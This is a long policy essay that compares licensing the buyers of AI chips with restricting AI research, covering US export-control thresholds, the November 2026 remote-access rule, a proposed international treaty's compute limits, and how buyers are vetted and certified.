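# Licensing the buyers of AI chips, compared with restricting AI research

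## Restricting chip buyers and restricting research

A government that wants to slow or steer advanced artificial intelligence can control who may buy and run large numbers of AI chips, or it can forbid some AI research or allow it only under supervision. Policy researchers call the first approach compute governance, where "compute" means computing power. The United States has used a version of it since October 2022 through export controls, which block sales of AI chips to many foreign buyers or require a licence for them. Restrictions on research exist mostly as bills and proposals.

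### Chips, algorithms and data

An AI chip is a data-centre processor built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. It is also called an accelerator or a high-end GPU (graphics processing unit), because engineers first designed such chips for graphics. Training, the stage in which a model learns from data, takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

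An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in the number formats common in training, and a real training run gets perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, one chip would need roughly 800 years to reach the EU's threshold, while 20,000 chips would need about two weeks. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the standard statement of the case for compute governance, mentions an Amazon cluster of that size. The chips must constantly exchange intermediate results, so developers normally put them close together on very fast networks. The largest sites have since grown far bigger, and a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

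Compute is one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Data is what a model learns from. Algorithms are the procedures that determine what the computer does with the data, including the model's layout and the training method. Skilled people, or "talent", produce all three inputs and combine them.

Researchers have measured how compute pays off. In its simplest form the relation, known as a scaling law, is

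L = a × C^(−b)

where L is the model's loss (its average error at, say, predicting the next word of a text), C is the compute used in training, and a and b are positive constants that experiments supply for a given design and training method. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^(−b). Gains continue, but each one costs ten times as much compute as the one before. Similar laws hold for the amount of data. Loss is not the same thing as capability, and skill at a particular task can jump suddenly while the loss falls smoothly.

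In the formula, limits on chip buyers hold down C, while limits on research try to stop the curve from getting steeper as better designs and training methods yield more from the same chips. For most of the deep-learning era, developers have relied heavily on increasing C. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350 million-fold in 13 years. The performance that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Larger purchases made up the difference, which is the main reason to think that controlling purchases could matter.

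A shortage of chips should also slow algorithmic work, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. It is hard to say by how much. The Transformer, the model design behind today's language models, came out of experiments that used about as much compute and data as earlier work.

### Four permissions

Discussions of "licensing AI chips" often conflate four permissions that go to different parties at different times. Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur wants to train a large model on 20,000 Nvidia chips.

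An export licence permits the exporter to ship the chips to Malaysia. The exporter applies for the licence, and in the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, grants or refuses it.

The company might also need buyer certification, which would allow it to acquire and hold chips from any source, perhaps up to a set number. It could need an operating licence to switch the chips on. A regulator can attach conditions to this licence, such as a ban on customers from certain countries, and can withdraw it years after the sale. A government could also require a permit for the particular model the company means to train, regardless of which chips it uses or who owns them.

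Restricting who buys chips does not necessarily restrict who does research with them, because the holder of a chip is often not its user. Most AI development takes place on rented chips in somebody else's data centre. A certified buyer can rent computing power to a company that would never have won certification, and a regulator who had looked only at the purchase would miss it. The US rule of 19 November 2026 was made to address this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to prevent firms from using data centres in third countries to get round restrictions on physical shipments. The rule partly extends control from the shipment of chips to their use. As the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, chips already installed abroad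 can need fresh authorisation if their operator starts to sell large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

Permission to train a particular model is the least developed of the four. Developers whose models exceed the EU threshold must assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents, but these duties fall well short of a permit requirement. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above a set size, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari points out that both schemes relied on developers' self-reported figures.

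### Banning research and supervising it

A ban makes a line of work illegal, however carefully it is done, while supervision lets the work continue under conditions such as an audit, an on-site inspector or a duty to stop when ordered. American politicians have proposed both for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors with little human involvement. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban it, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending proposals by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require developers to disclose such work and submit it to audit, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

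A single bill can also combine a ban with supervision. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, two progressive members of Congress, would permanently ban "superintelligence", which covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Other advanced development would pause until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison.

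The FRONTIER Act is closer to supervision than to a ban. It would let the government license independent organisations to assess AI companies, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes. But it would also give the commerce secretary an emergency power to suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", so supervision under the bill could turn into a temporary ban on a particular company.

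These proposals target people who build AI systems more than people who think about them. They would probably not cover a mathematician who worked out a better training method on paper. A restriction meant to hold back algorithmic progress would have to extend to experiments, publications and perhaps conversations, where the practical differences between a chip and an idea matter.

### What makes compute governable

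Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is a good target for regulation because officials can detect it, owners can keep people from using it, anyone can count it, and very few firms supply it. They rate the other inputs to AI on the same four properties.

| Input | Ease of detection | Ease of exclusion | Ease of counting | Concentration of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
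| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Large clusters are easy to detect mainly because of their size. A standard server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so the 20,000-chip Amazon cluster needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The buildings can cover several football fields and require permits and a power supply. A determined owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial plant, at extra cost. The more serious limit is that an outside observer can learn little about what a data centre is computing. Most large ones run ordinary workloads, and the observer cannot tell which model is being trained. Ideas have no comparable physical footprint. Researchers do leave traces (employers, publications, visas), which presumably explains their middling score, but knowing where a researcher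 works gives limited information about what she is working on.

Access to chips can be restricted because chips are physical and two users cannot use the same capacity at once. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else. Once an algorithm is published, it is available to everyone, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Sastry and colleagues also worry about fairness, because rules against sharing information may bind law-abiding and domestic researchers while foreigners and lawbreakers carry on. Developers can still keep others from using a method by not publishing it, for as long as it stays secret, and leading AI companies now publish much less about their methods than they did in the days of GPT-2. Governments can also exclude people, for example by refusing them work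 or student visas, but privacy and freedom of thought and association rightly limit how far a democratic government can go.

The biggest difference between regulating chips and regulating researchers is that chips are easier to measure. A regulator can count chips, look up each model's speed, memory and networking, and then write a clear legal threshold. No comparable unit exists for research talent. Citation counts would be a poor basis for deciding who needs a permit, because they favour older researchers and vary by field.

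The supply of AI chips is concentrated, so a government has few suppliers to regulate. In 2020 one Taiwanese company, TSMC, had about 90% of the contract market for manufacturing the most advanced chips. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes, and Nvidia designs more than 90% of data-centre GPUs. Research is more dispersed, though not evenly. Sastry and colleagues estimate that only some tens of organisations develop frontier AI, which makes it easier to supervise laboratories instead of restricting ideas.

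Concentration looks the least permanent of the four properties. Ansari argues that the period in which it makes hardware controls practical is already shrinking. The change is visible in China, where domestic chips have largely captured the market, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May that his company had "largely conceded" that market, in an interview quoted in Asianet Newsable's *China Could Reportedly Let BABA, ByteDance, DeepSeek Buy NVDA H200 Chips*. Huang has a commercial interest in looser export rules, which weakens his remark as evidence.

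The table's ratings are its makers' judgements and are not based on measurement. The table also covers only properties that make enforcement easier. If it included the burden on innocent users, or whether limiting the input would stop the harm in question, compute might not get four "High" ratings. Still, the central contrast seems right to me in its simplest form, which is that chips are scarce objects, unlike published ideas.

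### The law in late 2026

According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters already needed a US licence before the November rule to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries, wherever they operated. The rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excluded qualifying buyers headquartered in the US. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where transactions among preapproved entities are exempt. The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan for worldwide licensing. The Trump administration had declined to enforce that plan, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

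All these licences are for exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A US company buying chips for its own data centre in Texas doesn't need one. The main federal proposals would not change this. Crowell & Moring describe bills on data centres' energy use, model safety, kill switches and chip exports, none of which would require a licence to buy chips within the US.

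Malaysia is considering more oversight, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), but its plan is to require disclosure. Data centres would declare their electricity consumption and the number of chips they import, counting only those under US export control, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The government expects to bring a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027.

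China comes closest to approving domestic buyers. Companies there that want Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation older than Blackwell, must tell the authorities how many they need and why, according to The Straits Times, which cites a report in The Information based on unnamed sources. Officials also require that the chips be used only for training and process only public data, according to Asianet Newsable, which cites the same report. On paper, this combines permission to buy with permission to run. But it covers only one imported product, and it is meant to protect China's own chip industry and guard against cybersecurity risks. Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China, Lau and colleagues note.

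None of these three countries appears to require a general licence for domestic purchases of AI chips. The position elsewhere is less clear, and such a law may exist in another country. A government that adopted one to slow AI would have little experience to draw on apart from export controls, which the US government designed to keep computing power from rivals.

### Which restriction does more

Controlling chip buyers has limits that better enforcement would not remove. Some specialised models with dangerous uses need little compute. A finished model can be copied or stolen, and running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, even if training it took tens of thousands. As algorithms improve, the same number of chips can produce more capable models each year. Restrictions on research address this last problem directly, but they target the inputs to AI development that are hardest to observe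 and withhold.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) favour an eventual worldwide halt to frontier AI development but leave open how to sustain it. They ask how governments could use controls on specialised chips to do so, and they list as a separate question what levers exist besides compute and security. They also warn that frontier training may not always need the many thousands of advanced chips it requires now.

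The comparison therefore depends on which restriction does more to slow or steer advanced AI, how much each costs, limits liberty and allows abuse, and whether either can work without the other.

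## Which chips and how many require a licence

A law that licenses chip buyers has to say how fast a processor must be before the law applies to it, and how much computing power someone may hold or rent before needing permission. US export controls use a measure called total processing performance (TPP) for both purposes. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, borrow it for a draft treaty and give the formula as

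TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. These operations make up most of the computation in training a neural network. The 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies.

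An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 495 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. With 8-bit numbers the chip runs about twice as fast, but the bit length halves, so the TPP stays the same. A manufacturer cannot lower a chip's score by quoting its speed in another number format. The formula excludes "sparse" speeds, the higher speeds a chip can reach by skipping zeros.

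Regulators use a single chip's TPP to decide whether to control that product. In October 2023 BIS set the main limit at 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score. The rule of 19 November 2026 adds up the TPP of many controlled chips. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre abroad will provide more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies headquartered in China or another restricted country. That equals about 758 H100s, at 15,840 TPP each, or a smaller number of faster chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* rounds the H100 figure to 760, while The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate of 750.

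Selling even a few controlled chips directly to a Chinese company requires a licence, regardless of the 12,000,000 threshold. A data centre below the threshold may also need one because of the country it is in, or because a Chinese company uses more than half of its capacity, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

### From chips to training runs

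Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. They propose a far lower limit on chips, under which nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, or 253,440 TPP, outside declared and monitored sites. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, whichever chips supply it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A single Nvidia GB200 NVL72 server exceeds the limit.

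The treaty would also limit training runs directly, prohibiting any above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to submit their code and data for review, use only approved methods and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of models that existed before the agreement would be capped at 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and nobody can recall the copies already released.

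Scher and colleagues chose a chip limit low enough to make a prohibited run on unmonitored hardware impractically slow. The calculation is a division:

time = F ÷ (N × s × u)

F is the size of the training run in FLOP, N the number of chips, s the peak speed of each chip, and u the utilisation, or the share of peak speed that a real run achieves. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, an H100 delivers about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Sixteen H100s deliver 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so they would take about 18 days to pass 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24.

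The treaty's commentary gives shorter times because it assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which together make training two and a half times as fast. The treaty counts an 8-bit operation as one full operation, so using lower-precision numbers would not let developers perform more operations within their allowance. The table compares both sets of assumptions.

| Size of run | 16 H100s (16-bit, 40%) | 16 H100s (8-bit, 50%) | 750 H100s (16-bit, 40%) | 750 H100s (8-bit, 50%) |
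|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 18 days | 7 days | 9 hours | 4 hours |
| 10^23 FLOP | 6 months | 10 weeks | 4 days | 1.6 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 2 years | 39 days | 16 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 50 years | 20 years | 13 months | 5 months |

Real projects would take longer than these times, which assume that the chips run day and night without failures, that utilisation does not fall as the cluster grows, and that the developer gets the run right on the first attempt.

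The commentary checks the 16-chip limit against 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but not against the 10^23 FLOP ceiling for retraining older models. Under the commentary's assumptions, someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could exceed that ceiling in about ten weeks. This is probably also the more likely violation, because it starts from a capable model that anyone can download.

A cluster at the US threshold would exceed the treaty's threshold for outright prohibition in under six weeks, even on the slower assumptions. In about four months it could complete a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025. Yet ChinaTalk calls this number of chips "a very small cluster's worth", and it is small compared with a data centre that has 400,000 newer chips.

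The two limits differ so much because they serve different aims. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the US aim as denying companies from certain countries enough computing power to train or run advanced models that could threaten US security. A small cluster does little to close the gap with American developers, so the US government can tolerate it. Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from approaching a dangerous level of capability. They deliberately set their limits low because no one knows how much training would produce it.

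### Split orders and linked sites

Buyers could evade a limit on the size of each shipment by placing many small orders. The AI Diffusion Rule therefore counted everything that one recipient got in a calendar year, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains. Buyers can also divide their orders among subsidiaries. To prevent this, the November rule classifies a customer by the headquarters of its ultimate parent company.

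Dividing the chips themselves among several places is harder to stop. Ten groups of 16 H100s, in ten buildings, would cost about $5 million at 2025 prices. If they could train together as efficiently as a single cluster, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months at 40% utilisation, though in practice slow connections between the buildings would delay them. The treaty would forbid this, because it counts chips that work together on a task as one cluster, wherever they are. It also bars owners from breaking up a cluster or rotating chips among sites to escape monitoring. But inspectors would still have to discover that ten small and apparently lawful groups were working together.

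The US rule counts the computing power of "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents 400 H100s to a Chinese company at a site in Johor and another 400 at a site in Singapore. Each site provides 6.3 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is 12.7 million, which is above it.

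The definition could cover a good deal of ordinary business. Cloud companies routinely copy data and shift work between sites for reliability, even when no one is training a model across them. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to restricted customers from everything else. It also names the threshold and the method of adding up as key issues for industry comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

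It is also unclear whose use counts towards the total. Katten advise operators to track the computing they allocate to each customer group, which suggests a separate total for each corporate family. Morrison Foerster say the limit applies to computing for "companies" from restricted countries. On that wording, two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each might together trigger the licence requirement.

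The treaty counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they share work. Internet service outside data centres is slower than that, so the connection test should spare home users. Under the stricter location test, three servers with eight H100s each exceed the limit on cluster size if they are in the same building. Read literally, the test would apply even if three unrelated companies each owned one of the servers and rented space from the same landlord.

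### Chips already sold

Rules for new purchases do not cover chips that people already own. The November rule applies to some of these chips when their use changes, as the National Law Review pointed out. It also gives data centres that already serve restricted customers 90 days to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule leaves open which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

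The treaty would go much further. Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, put it in a declared facility and register its chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger data centre and use them remotely. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Scher and colleagues insist on covering old chips because they think the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Secret projects could still have enough old chips to train a dangerous model, even though new chips far outnumber them.

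Aarne and Petrie are fairly hopeful about a chip census in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of security devices that could enforce agreements from within AI chips. The census could start from manufacturers' sales records, and a few multinational companies hold the vast majority of data-centre chips. They concede that nobody could conclusively prove that a government had no secret data centre, since it might be able to make companies falsify their records.

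A census works less well when it has to find smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues judge that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy too. They call 1,000 "unclear" and expect detection to be quite difficult below 100. An inspector with satellite images and electricity data might miss a cluster at the US threshold and would almost certainly miss one at the treaty's threshold of 16 chips. Finding clusters that small would depend on sales records, mandatory declarations and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues admit that their limit would be challenging to enforce, and say they chose it partly because a lower one would be even less feasible.

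### When chip designs change

Limiting one property of a chip gives manufacturers a reason to change that property and keep the rest. The first US controls, in October 2022, relied partly on interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. A manufacturer could sell a chip legally by slowing its connections without reducing its arithmetic speed. A year later BIS replaced interconnect speed with performance density, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by its area, and using this measure makes it harder to avoid a per-chip limit by combining many small, efficient chips. For products just under the new limits, BIS created a "gray zone" in which exporters must notify the government before shipping.

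The revised definition seems to have worked. Aarne and Petrie say that it covered the relevant chips and that widespread smuggling then replaced legal workarounds. Smuggling is a serious failure of enforcement, but it suggests that buyers could no longer legally buy the chips they wanted.

TPP is also incomplete because it measures arithmetic but not memory, and a chip that cannot fetch data quickly enough spends much of its time waiting. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters in training but argue that operations per second matter more. A regulator could add a memory limit to the definition, but that would make the rule more complicated. The first controls had already drawn a complaint about complexity, among the 43 public comments that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) answered. The commenter wrote that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the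 controls, and that other companies would either break them unknowingly or refuse lawful sales to be safe. BIS disagreed but still simplified the calculation.

Even if a measure is sound, its thresholds need updating from time to time because algorithms keep improving. Under the treaty, the head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days. The United States or China could then veto the change. Aarne and Petrie also expect governments to keep renegotiating, but they see less need to hold capabilities below a fixed level. They think the developers with the most compute will stay ahead and can use their stronger systems to counter the risks from weaker ones, so rules need only govern the frontier as it moves. Anyone who thinks the frontier systems are the main danger will find little reassurance in this argument.

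### Gaming cards

Aarne and Petrie say the best gaming graphics cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than data-centre GPUs, and are arguably better value for money. A government could require owners to register powerful gaming cards, ban their sale to consumers, or exempt them from licensing.

Aarne and Petrie favour exempting gaming cards, as long as governments make reasonable efforts to stop anyone from stockpiling them or using them for large-scale computing. They argue that major companies already avoid consumer cards for legal and practical reasons, and that inspectors and intelligence agencies would soon notice if a company or government started to use them in bulk. The world's stock of gaming cards is probably too small for large-scale use, and a single buyer would become more conspicuous with each card it bought. They also doubt that anyone will ever train a very powerful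 model across large numbers of home computers. Criminals could still use a few cards to run or modify a model, but they will have only weaker models if developers protect their strongest ones from theft. If a few cards did turn out to be dangerous, restricting new sales would help little, because governments could not practically recall the cards already in people's homes.

The point about stockpiling is convincing for a threshold of 750 H100s but much less so for one of 16. Suppose a gaming card has a third of an H100's TPP. A buyer would need more than 2,200 cards to match the US threshold, and an order of that size is hard to hide. Forty-nine cards would exceed the treaty's limit, and a patient buyer could collect them from ordinary shops. The argument about protected models is also weaker than it looks, because developers have already released the weights (the learned numbers that make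 up a model) of many capable systems, and later security measures can't withdraw them.

A better exemption would let anyone buy a gaming card without a licence but count a room full of them like any other chips. The treaty comes close to this. It has no special category for consumer products and applies to any chips that an owner could configure for AI, once their combined speed passes 16 H100-equivalents. Governments would make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent but would not have to register every card. Aarne and Petrie suggest lighter measures, such as random checks on whether distributors sold their cards to ordinary consumers, or a small tax on cards with fast networking. The tax would cost gamers little, since they rarely need to connect cards into a cluster.

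### Gaps and burdens

The US threshold applies to a single data centre or to linked ones, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without passing it. The company could not easily combine all 7,000 chips in one training run, but it could run ten separate projects, each able to reach 10^24 FLOP in about six weeks. The rule also does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, according to ChinaTalk, which expects BIS to clarify this. The threshold counts only computing for companies from restricted countries, so it does not limit how much anyone else may use.

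BIS expects the US rule to add only about a hundred licence applications a year, ChinaTalk reports. The wider burden falls on data-centre operators outside the United States and their suppliers, who must find out who owns their customers and keep a running total for those from restricted countries. A European data centre with ordinary customers can still buy American chips, Katten notes, though it will have more paperwork.

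The treaty's limits would apply to everyone, including the governments that signed it. Few hobbyists would be affected, since very few individuals own $500,000 worth of AI chips, but a university department, a hospital or a small company could. Owners above the limit would have to accept monitoring and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A researcher with no interest in superintelligence would need foreign inspectors to approve a run that takes 750 H100s about nine hours, unless the technical body had exempted that kind of work. The body could exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

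Despite that intrusion, the treaty's limits on training would not stop people from using existing models to do harm. Scher and colleagues accept this because, as of August 2025, they did not think existing systems could do much to advance superintelligence just by running. They warn that monitoring would be harder if capable systems were developed before the agreement was in place.

A government can set different thresholds for registration and licensing. Aarne and Petrie suggest a fairly low threshold for registering data-centre chips, because a registry costs little to run and would make it much easier to extend controls later if smaller clusters turn out to be dangerous. An owner of 20 H100s might then only have to declare them, while an owner of several hundred would need a licence.

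## How a buyer is vetted and approved

A buyer above the licensing threshold has to tell officials who owns it, who will use the chips and for what, and how it will guard the site. US export rules have dealt with buyers in four ways since 2024. Officials can certify a buyer once for many purchases, judge each sale separately, list approved companies by name, or exempt every company headquartered in the United States. Certification comes closest to a general buyer's licence. The US government designed a detailed certification scheme for data centres in 2024 and 2025, then abandoned it.

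### From filing to decision

Suppose the company in Kuala Lumpur now orders its 20,000 chips. The supplier applies to BIS for the export licence, so the company has to give the supplier details of its owners, customers and plans to include in the application. Commerce officials share the file with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The regulations give the agencies 90 days to decide the case or send it to the president, though the time officials spend waiting for more information doesn't count.

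An applicant's chances depend heavily on which review policy applies. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to show why its case deserves an exception. Case-by-case review has no default. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a presumption of approval now applies to buyers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and in the older licence countries that are under no US arms embargo. Most sales to China and other embargoed countries face a presumption of denial.

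Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* reports that BIS will review applications for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial. Officials will also consider how well each country's export controls work and how closely its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. A company with an excellent record could therefore be denied a licence because its government has weak controls or cooperates poorly.

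If a foreign data centre can't or won't say who owns its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows the chips will go to a restricted use, as Holland & Knight explain. The supplier would then need a licence even if all the customers were harmless, so the buyer can't easily refuse to answer questions.

### The validated end user

In 2007 BIS began certifying "validated end users", named companies that could receive listed goods at listed sites without a separate licence for each shipment. It opened the programme to data centres in October 2024. Applicants had to describe their ownership, their current and expected customers, their equipment, their physical and digital security, and their procedures for screening users. They also had to let American officials inspect the site.

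A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decided each case. Its members had to agree unanimously to admit a company, so any one department could block an applicant, but a majority could remove a company already approved.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added limits on quantity and divided certification into universal and national status. Companies from the United States and 18 close allies could seek universal status, which covered data centres in most of the world. Companies from other countries, apart from those under an arms embargo, could seek national status for one country at a time. Buyers without certification could still place small orders or share a limited allowance for their country.

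| Buyer | Limit under the AI Diffusion Rule | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One company placing small orders | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 |
| All uncertified buyers in one country, beyond small orders | 790 million TPP over 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| One company with national status, in one country | 5.06 billion TPP by the end of 2027 | 320,000 |
| One company with universal status | 7% of its worldwide computing power in any one country outside the allied group, and 25% in all such countries together | Depends on the company's size |

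An American company with universal status also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. A company with a million H100-equivalents could have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia. One with 20,000 could have put only 1,400 there, fewer than anyone could order in a year without certification. Universal status therefore mainly benefited the largest cloud companies.

Certified companies had to secure their buildings and networks to roughly the FedRAMP High standard, which US agencies require for their most sensitive unclassified cloud data. They also had to vet staff and customers and report regularly on the chips they held. In return, they could buy chips up to their limit without seeking further approval. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says the rule was meant to give buyers who accepted safety and security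 conditions access to the large clusters that advanced training requires.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. According to Morrison Foerster, companies could not be sure during that time whether the parts that restated earlier BIS guidance still applied. The rule of 19 November 2026 removed the country tiers, the small-order exception and the certification of data centres.

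This history is weak evidence against certifying buyers. The objections were to the whole worldwide scheme, including its limits on friendly countries, and the administration dropped it before companies had to comply with its main conditions. Nobody therefore knows whether the inspections and reports would have caught a dishonest buyer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has more experience with taking certificates away, because the older programme for factories continued. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) accompanied a rule that removed companies from that programme. In August 2025 BIS announced that Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip factories in China would lose their status after 120 days, and it later gave them licences for one year at a time. A company that has already built a factory or data centre around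 its certificate has little choice but to accept the new terms.

### Approving each sale to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The memory limit partly makes up for TPP not measuring memory speed, since the H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed but has faster memory.

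The easier review applies only to chips shipped directly from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. It has a better chance of approval if it keeps the chips in Shenzhen, although American inspectors would find a site there much harder to visit.

Applicants have to certify a long list of facts and supply evidence for many of them. Some of the information comes from the exporter and some from the Chinese customer.

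| Subject | What the applicant must provide | Who supplies the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Speed, memory, networking and power figures, with an explanation of any change since launch | Exporter, with a check by an independent laboratory |
| American customers | Data showing that the sale will not delay any US order or take factory capacity away from US users | Exporter |
| Volume | US shipments to date, and evidence that exports to China and Macau stay within 50% of US volume | Exporter |
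| Use | Confirmation that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and that no prohibited party will take part or get remote access | Exporter |
| Customer checks | The buyer's know-your-customer procedures | Buyer |
| Renters | A list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran | Buyer |
| Trained models | Assurance that cloud companies will not pass model weights to undisclosed users without BIS approval, or give prohibited parties access to what they train | Buyer |
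| Site | A description of its physical security | Buyer |

The only facts that an outsider must check are the chip's technical figures. A laboratory tests a sample that it chooses from each batch, to confirm that chips sold as H200s are H200s. It must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters that use it then lose the easier review until they find another.

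The checks on the buyer are looser, even though the buyer is surely the less certain side of the transaction for a government worried about misuse. BIS promises to routinely confirm the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but the rule does not require a visit to the Chinese site or an independent audit of the buyer's customer records. The data-centre programme, by contrast, required applicants to accept inspections.

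The volume condition is a ratio:

E ≤ 0.5 × U

U is the total TPP of a product that its maker has shipped to users in the United States since launch, and E is the total TPP exported to China and Macau. The rule's introduction uses the number of products shipped instead of TPP, which gives the same answer when an application covers one model of chip. If American customers had received 600,000 H200s, China could receive 300,000, or about 4.75 billion TPP. That is nearly 400 times the rented computing power that triggers a licence under the November rule.

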